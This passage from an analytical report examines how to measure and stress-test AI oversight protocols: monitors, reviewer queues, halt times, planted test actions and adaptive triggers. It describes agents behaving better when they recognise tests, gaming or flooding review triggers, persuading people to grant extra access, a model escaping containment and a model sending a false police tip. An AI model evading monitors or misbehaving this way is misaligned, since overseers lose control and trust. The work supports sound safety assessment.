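The argument is weaker on what happens once society is vulnerable. Stix and colleagues believe that a state of vulnerability would, on most paths, eventually lead to a loss of control. That follows if the yearly probability of a catalyst stays above some fixed level. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one catalyst is 39% after 50 years and 63% after 100. But if safeguards improved fast enough to halve the yearly probability each year, starting from 1%, the cumulative chance would never reach 2%. Most malfunctions would not be catalysts anyway. For example, a model that explains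 the wrong word has malfunctioned without using any of its access. Stix and colleagues call their mapping of the future speculative and do not estimate how likely a loss of control is.

The larger objection is that worst-case reasoning can rule out every deployment. Any protocol fails if the monitor is off and the reviewer is asleep, and no developer can show that the probability of this is zero. A standard that rejects every protocol gives a company no reason to prefer a good one to a bad one. It also demands more than a safety case is meant to show, which is that a system is acceptably safe.

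Stix and colleagues draw a less strict conclusion. They would rule out only a few deployments regardless of the benefits and safeguards, such as giving an AI direct control of nuclear weapons. For the rest, they recommend limiting where people use a system, what tools and resources it can reach, and what it may do with them. If a state of vulnerability arises despite these limits, they want layers of monitoring, control and emergency planning to keep the danger in "perennial suspension". However, a company can't use their zero-probability condition to decide which of the remaining deployments to accept.

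Limits on access can cap the loss from an agent, whether it is hostile or faulty. Suppose a company lets a coding agent make payments, but the bank refuses payments beyond a total of $10,000 a day and an accountant checks the transactions every evening. A hostile agent and a faulty one could each lose at most $10,000 through those payments before the accountant looked. If the company can bear that loss, it can go ahead without estimating the probability of either. Without the cap, the loss might be $5 million, and the company would need strong evidence about the monitor, the reviewer and the agent itself.

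The cap helps only while it stays in place, and it limits only harm that passes through the bank. Stix and colleagues expect businesses to relax such limits as AI systems become more useful, and warn that more advanced systems might find ways around the restrictions or persuade people to grant them extra access. An assessor who relies on the cap therefore has to treat it as something that could fail, and ask who can raise it, whether the agent can influence that person, and how soon anyone else would notice.

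## Whether an oversight protocol's failure conditions can be measured

An assessor can check whether a payment cap held last month because the bank records every payment. Most parts of a protocol produce less complete records. The worked examples so far used invented detection rates and blind spots, but a company stress-testing its own protocol would have to find the real ones.

A stress test requires a model of the system, quantities the analyst can vary, and a measure of performance. Water planners start with established simulators and, in California, records covering more than a thousand years. A company that replaces its AI model twice a year has about six months of logs for each version.

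Actuaries can test a model of flood risk against records of floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened and that few near misses are well documented. An oversight protocol is easier to test, because many of its parts are used every day. For example, a company can simulate its review queue and compare the predicted waiting times for last month with its logs. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation, meaning that modellers check the components when they cannot check the whole.

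### Response time

Response time is the easiest quantity to measure, since computers record when things happen, but the result depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI's *Control Room*, named after the company's central system for halting research jobs, counts its 35-second limit from the decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”*, by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), counts the 35 seconds from when the system receives the order. If a manager takes ten minutes to pass on a decision, the response time is ten minutes longer under the first definition.

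The 35-second maximum comes from a cache in the step that checks whether a job may keep using the model. This limit applies to research jobs. OpenAI has separate arrangements for its public services, so a safety case for a deployed agent would need its own figure.

The steps before the order take much longer. In August 2026, before it announced Control Room, the company published targets for them in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system bringing worrying activity to light. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were otherwise expected to pause the activity. If every step used its full allowance, the total would be:

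*30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds = 60 minutes 35 seconds*

That would exceed a one-hour threshold by 35 seconds. The halt takes about 1% of the total time, so only a faster alert or faster checking could shorten the total much. Timing also starts when the monitoring system detects the activity, which may be long after the harmful action.

An automatic shutdown can fail even when response times meet their targets. In the September 2026 incident, the alert and the first human response came well within the targets, but, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the automatic shutdown failed and someone had to stop the run by hand. An assessor therefore needs to know how often a stop works as well as how long it takes. Drills can measure both, but it takes many to show that the failure rate is low. After 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure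 rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

Design can make some of these measurements less important. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system blocks all requests to use the model until service returns. An outage delays the company's research but does not leave a model running without a way to stop it.

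Detection can take far longer than any of these steps. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model sent a false tip to a police website and that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. After a delay that long, the speed of the halt would have made no difference. The two months also combine the time taken to notice the tip with the time taken to report it. A company that notices on the first day but reports two months later needs a better reporting procedure, while one that takes two months to notice needs a better monitor. To tell these cases apart, an assessor needs separate times for the action, the alert, the first human check, the order, the halt and the report.

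Even a complete set of response times covers only detected incidents. An action that nobody has noticed yet has no response time, so the average in the log will be shorter than the true average.

### Reviewer workload

Companies can easily count flagged actions and reviewers on duty, and an assessor can generally trust the counts. It is harder to measure whether reviewers are paying attention. A reviewer who clears 40 actions an hour may be quick or may have stopped reading. The company can test this by planting harmful actions in the queue and comparing how many the reviewer catches on quiet and busy shifts.

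Workload also depends on how sensitive the monitor is. Suppose the monitor flags 92% of harmful actions and sends each reviewer 15 flagged actions an hour, when a reviewer can read 20. The company then makes the monitor more sensitive, so that it flags 96% of harmful actions but sends each reviewer 30 an hour, only two thirds of which can be read in time. If reviewers pick actions at random, the share of harmful actions flagged and read in time falls from 92% to 64%. An assessor who varied the detection rate and the workload separately would test combinations that no setting of the monitor can produce.

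OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same trade-off. The company built safeguards for a model that works alone for long periods. It made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned the safeguards to interrupt users less often without weakening protection.

### Detection rates and shared blind spots

The company can estimate how often the monitor misses harmful actions, which a log cannot show, by planting some and counting how many it catches. Suppose the company plants 200 and the monitor catches 184, or 92%. In the earlier example, where a reviewer reads whatever the monitor lets through, the protocol failed if the monitor caught less than 90%. With 200 tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 95%, so the assessor can't tell whether it is above or below 90%. The assessor would need about 900 planted actions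 to distinguish 92% from 90%.

The assessor does not need to measure the shared blind spot, *b*, on its own, which looks harder because nobody can see directly which actions a reviewer was bound to miss. The miss rate depends on the share of the monitor's misses that the reviewer catches, and the assessor can measure that share. If the monitor catches 92% of harmful actions, the protocol passes if the reviewer catches at least 37.5% of the rest. Testing the reviewer on a general sample of harmful actions would overstate this share, because the sample would include easy cases that the monitor would have stopped.

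A good monitor misses too few actions to measure the reviewer's catch rate precisely. Of the 200 planted actions, only 16 reach the reviewer. If the reviewer catches eight, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

The assessor could also skip the separate figures and count how many planted actions get past both safeguards. If the true miss rate is 4%, the assessor needs about 2,000 planted actions to show that it is below 5%. At 200 a month, that would take ten months, and the company may have changed its model by then.

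These ranges account only for sampling error, not for kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant, which an adversary may prefer. The company also has to decide whether to count actions or tasks. OpenAI's new monitor for long-running models examines whole tasks, because a sequence of steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve even if each step looks acceptable. Its detection rate would have to be measured per task, so planting single actions would not measure it.

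### The gap between tests and real use

Planted actions test the monitor and the reviewer. To learn how often the agent would do something harmful, a company has to test the agent, which may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the agent takes a harmful action in 2% of ordinary tasks but never in a task it recognises as a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the company will measure a rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 0.4% without bringing the estimate closer to 2%.

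Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised this problem and also pointed to benchmarks that have become too easy, developers who aim for high scores, and unreported results. Benchmarks can show that an AI has an ability, but they are much less informative about how likely the AI is to use it.

The gap can appear without any deception. When OpenAI gave a small number of staff access to its long-running model, it observed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and replayed a small set of the original situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the safeguards improved on known failures, but weaker evidence about how they would handle unfamiliar ones. Even the known cases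 are hard to repeat, since the replays could not reproduce the original conditions exactly.

A company can estimate the gap between test results and real use by recording what its tests predict before a limited release, then comparing that prediction with the first month of monitored use. If the tests predict two unwanted actions per 10,000 tasks and the monitor finds ten, the tests underestimated the rate by a factor of at least five, because the monitor will have missed some.

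### Incident records, experts and correlation

Records from other companies could fill some of the gaps, but workshop participants doubted their quality. Developers tend to publicise successes more than failures. An entry may record an incident without specifying which tools the AI used, or how much of the harm was due to the AI rather than people. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to test a model against past events.

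Experts can estimate figures when records are lacking. Jackson and colleagues think expert estimates are increasingly used partly to compensate for weak tests. But experts need data to calibrate their judgement, and an expert's estimate of a blind spot should not count as separate evidence if it rests on the same 16 missed actions. Using a language model as the expert adds another difficulty, because the estimate then comes from the same kind of system that the company is assessing.

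Correlations between the protocol's figures make its failure conditions harder to measure. The monitor's sensitivity affects both detection rate and workload, and a more capable agent could worsen several figures at once. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling every correlation can introduce new quantities too uncertain for the model to be useful.

A correlation between detection rate and workload can change how likely an oversight protocol is to fail. If an assessor has already calculated performance for every combination of the two, the correlation doesn't change which combinations cause failure, because each result stays the same however often that combination occurs.

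### How precise the figures need to be

A threat-first assessor needs most of the same figures. The chance that an outsider steals customer records depends on the monitor's miss rate, and planted actions measure that rate no better for a threat-first assessor than for a vulnerability-first one. The threat-first assessor also needs the number of attempts. Experts in the earlier example put this between 5 and 65 a year, so the estimated harm could vary 13-fold even if every other figure were exact. A vulnerability-first assessor can find out whether the miss rate exceeds 5% without knowing the number of attempts.

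That assessor needs to know only which side of the threshold the protocol is on, so rough figures are enough if the protocol is far from it. For example, if there is an hour to stop the agent and the alert arrives within ten minutes, it hardly matters whether the halt takes 35 seconds or 350. Jackson and colleagues make the general point that an error in a figure matters less if large changes in that figure barely affect the result.

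The advantage disappears close to the threshold. Telling a 4% miss rate from a 5% one takes about 2,000 planted actions, while a threat-first assessor who only wants to rank two safeguards may need to know only that the miss rate is between 3% and 10%. The workshop reached a compatible conclusion, that deciding whether a system has crossed a threshold and choosing between safeguards may call for different models. The first requires a model that specifies the boundary clearly, and the second requires one that represents the causes accurately.

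A company can sometimes avoid the expense by improving the protocol so that its miss rate falls further below the threshold. If better training led reviewers to catch 75% of the monitor's misses instead of 50%, the protocol's miss rate would fall from 4% to 2%. About 250 planted actions would then be enough to show that it is below 5%. Improving the protocol also makes it safer, and may cost less than measuring the old one precisely.

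### Triggers and prepared responses

Some quantities will change after the assessor has measured them. Adaptive policymaking is a planning method for this situation. Planners adopt a basic plan, work out what could make it fail, and choose quantities to monitor, called signposts. For each signpost, they set a trigger, the level at which they will act, and prepare the response in advance. The Inland Empire water agency's rule of comparing supply with demand every five years was a simple version.

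Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau applied the method to Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport in *Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (2010). An airport's planners cannot know how fast demand will grow, whether the main airline will keep its hub there, or how much noise the neighbours will tolerate. In a conventional master plan, they pick a forecast and build for it. Under an adaptive plan, the airport could start with steps that are useful in most futures and prepare for larger ones, for example by reserving land for a runway without committing to build it.

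A trigger has to come early enough for the response to work:

*trigger = failure level − (fastest likely growth × time to respond)*

Suppose, with invented figures, that Schiphol's terminals can handle 80 million passengers a year, a new terminal takes five years to build, and traffic grows by at most 3 million passengers a year. The airport should start building when traffic reaches 80 − (3 × 5) = 65 million. If traffic never gets there, the airport has saved the cost of a terminal. Other signposts would have other responses:

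| Signpost | Trigger | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers per year | 65 million | Start building the terminal |
| Noise | 90% of the legal limit | Move holiday flights to a smaller airport |
| Main airline's share of flights | A fall of ten percentage points in a year | Put expansion on hold and seek other airlines |
| Several triggers in one year | Any three | Reconsider the whole plan |

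The last row matters because prepared responses suit only the problems planners foresaw. When several assumptions fail together, the basic plan may be wrong.

The same formula works for the company's reviewers, who fall behind when each has more than 21 flagged actions an hour. Suppose the company finds from its logs that this load can grow by two every ten minutes. A reserve reviewer needs 30 minutes to start work, during which the load could grow by six, so the company should call one in when the load reaches 15. Pausing the less urgent agents takes five minutes, during which the load could grow by one, so the company should pause them when it reaches 20.

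| Flagged actions per reviewer, as an hourly rate | Response | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Call the reserve reviewer | 30 minutes |
| 20 | Pause the agents doing less urgent work | 5 minutes |
| 21 | Pause all agents automatically | Almost none |

In the safety case, the company could then claim that reviewers read at least 95% of flagged actions within the hour, because it adds reviewers or pauses agents before the load becomes too great. Its evidence would include the logs used to estimate the growth rate, timed drills for calling the reserve reviewer, tests of the automatic pause, and the name of the person responsible for each response. The assessor would no longer have to predict the coming year's workload.

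The claim could fail if the load jumped faster than it ever has before, in which case only the automatic pause would help. It could also fail if reviewers slowed down. At only ten actions an hour, they would fall behind well before the load reached 15, and the company would call for help too late. Also monitoring the age of the oldest unread action would reveal this, because that age rises whether the queue is growing or the reviewers are slowing.

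An agent that knew the triggers could keep the load just below 15, but reviewers working at their normal speed would still read everything in time. It could also flood the queue, but that would get the agent paused. The greater danger is that managers tire of the pauses and raise the trigger, so the safety case should specify who may change it and on what evidence.

Triggers work less well for quantities that the company can measure only roughly. Suppose it plants 200 harmful actions every month and acts if the reviewer catches six or fewer of the 16 that the monitor misses. Even if the reviewer's true catch rate stayed at 50%, this trigger would go off by chance in about 23% of months. A lower trigger would cause fewer false alarms but would take longer to reveal a growing blind spot. Pooling several months of results would help but would delay the warning.

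### What each order costs

Threat-first work depends on scarce experts, who may need a month for each of Murray and colleagues' risk models. Workshop participants doubted that risk modellers have the resources to keep up with changing threats. A small company can still write a rough list of threats in an afternoon.

A vulnerability-first assessment requires people who can build a simulation and who know how the protocol works in practice. The queue calculation fits in a spreadsheet and uses logs that the company should be keeping anyway. Running the monitor is more expensive, and OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. A company pays this for safety, however it writes its safety case.

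Planted actions take the most work. If each takes 15 minutes to write and check, 2,000 of them take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's time. Writing them also requires someone who can imagine what an adversary would do. A company that starts from failure conditions therefore still needs threat expertise, but it can postpone that work until it knows which figures are close to the threshold.

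A full stress test is worth its cost if it is likely enough to change a decision that matters. Suppose the test costs $150,000, and finding an unknown failure would save the company $500,000. The test pays for itself if the chance of finding one is above 30%. For an agent that can lose at most $10,000 before an accountant notices, the company would do better to test whether that limit holds. It can also skip the full test if it will replace the protocol before the results arrive, or if arithmetic already shows that the protocol fails, as when the time allowed for each step adds up to more than an hour. A full test makes much more sense for an agent that could destroy all of the company's records and backups, provided that the company is willing to keep the agent switched off if the protocol fails.
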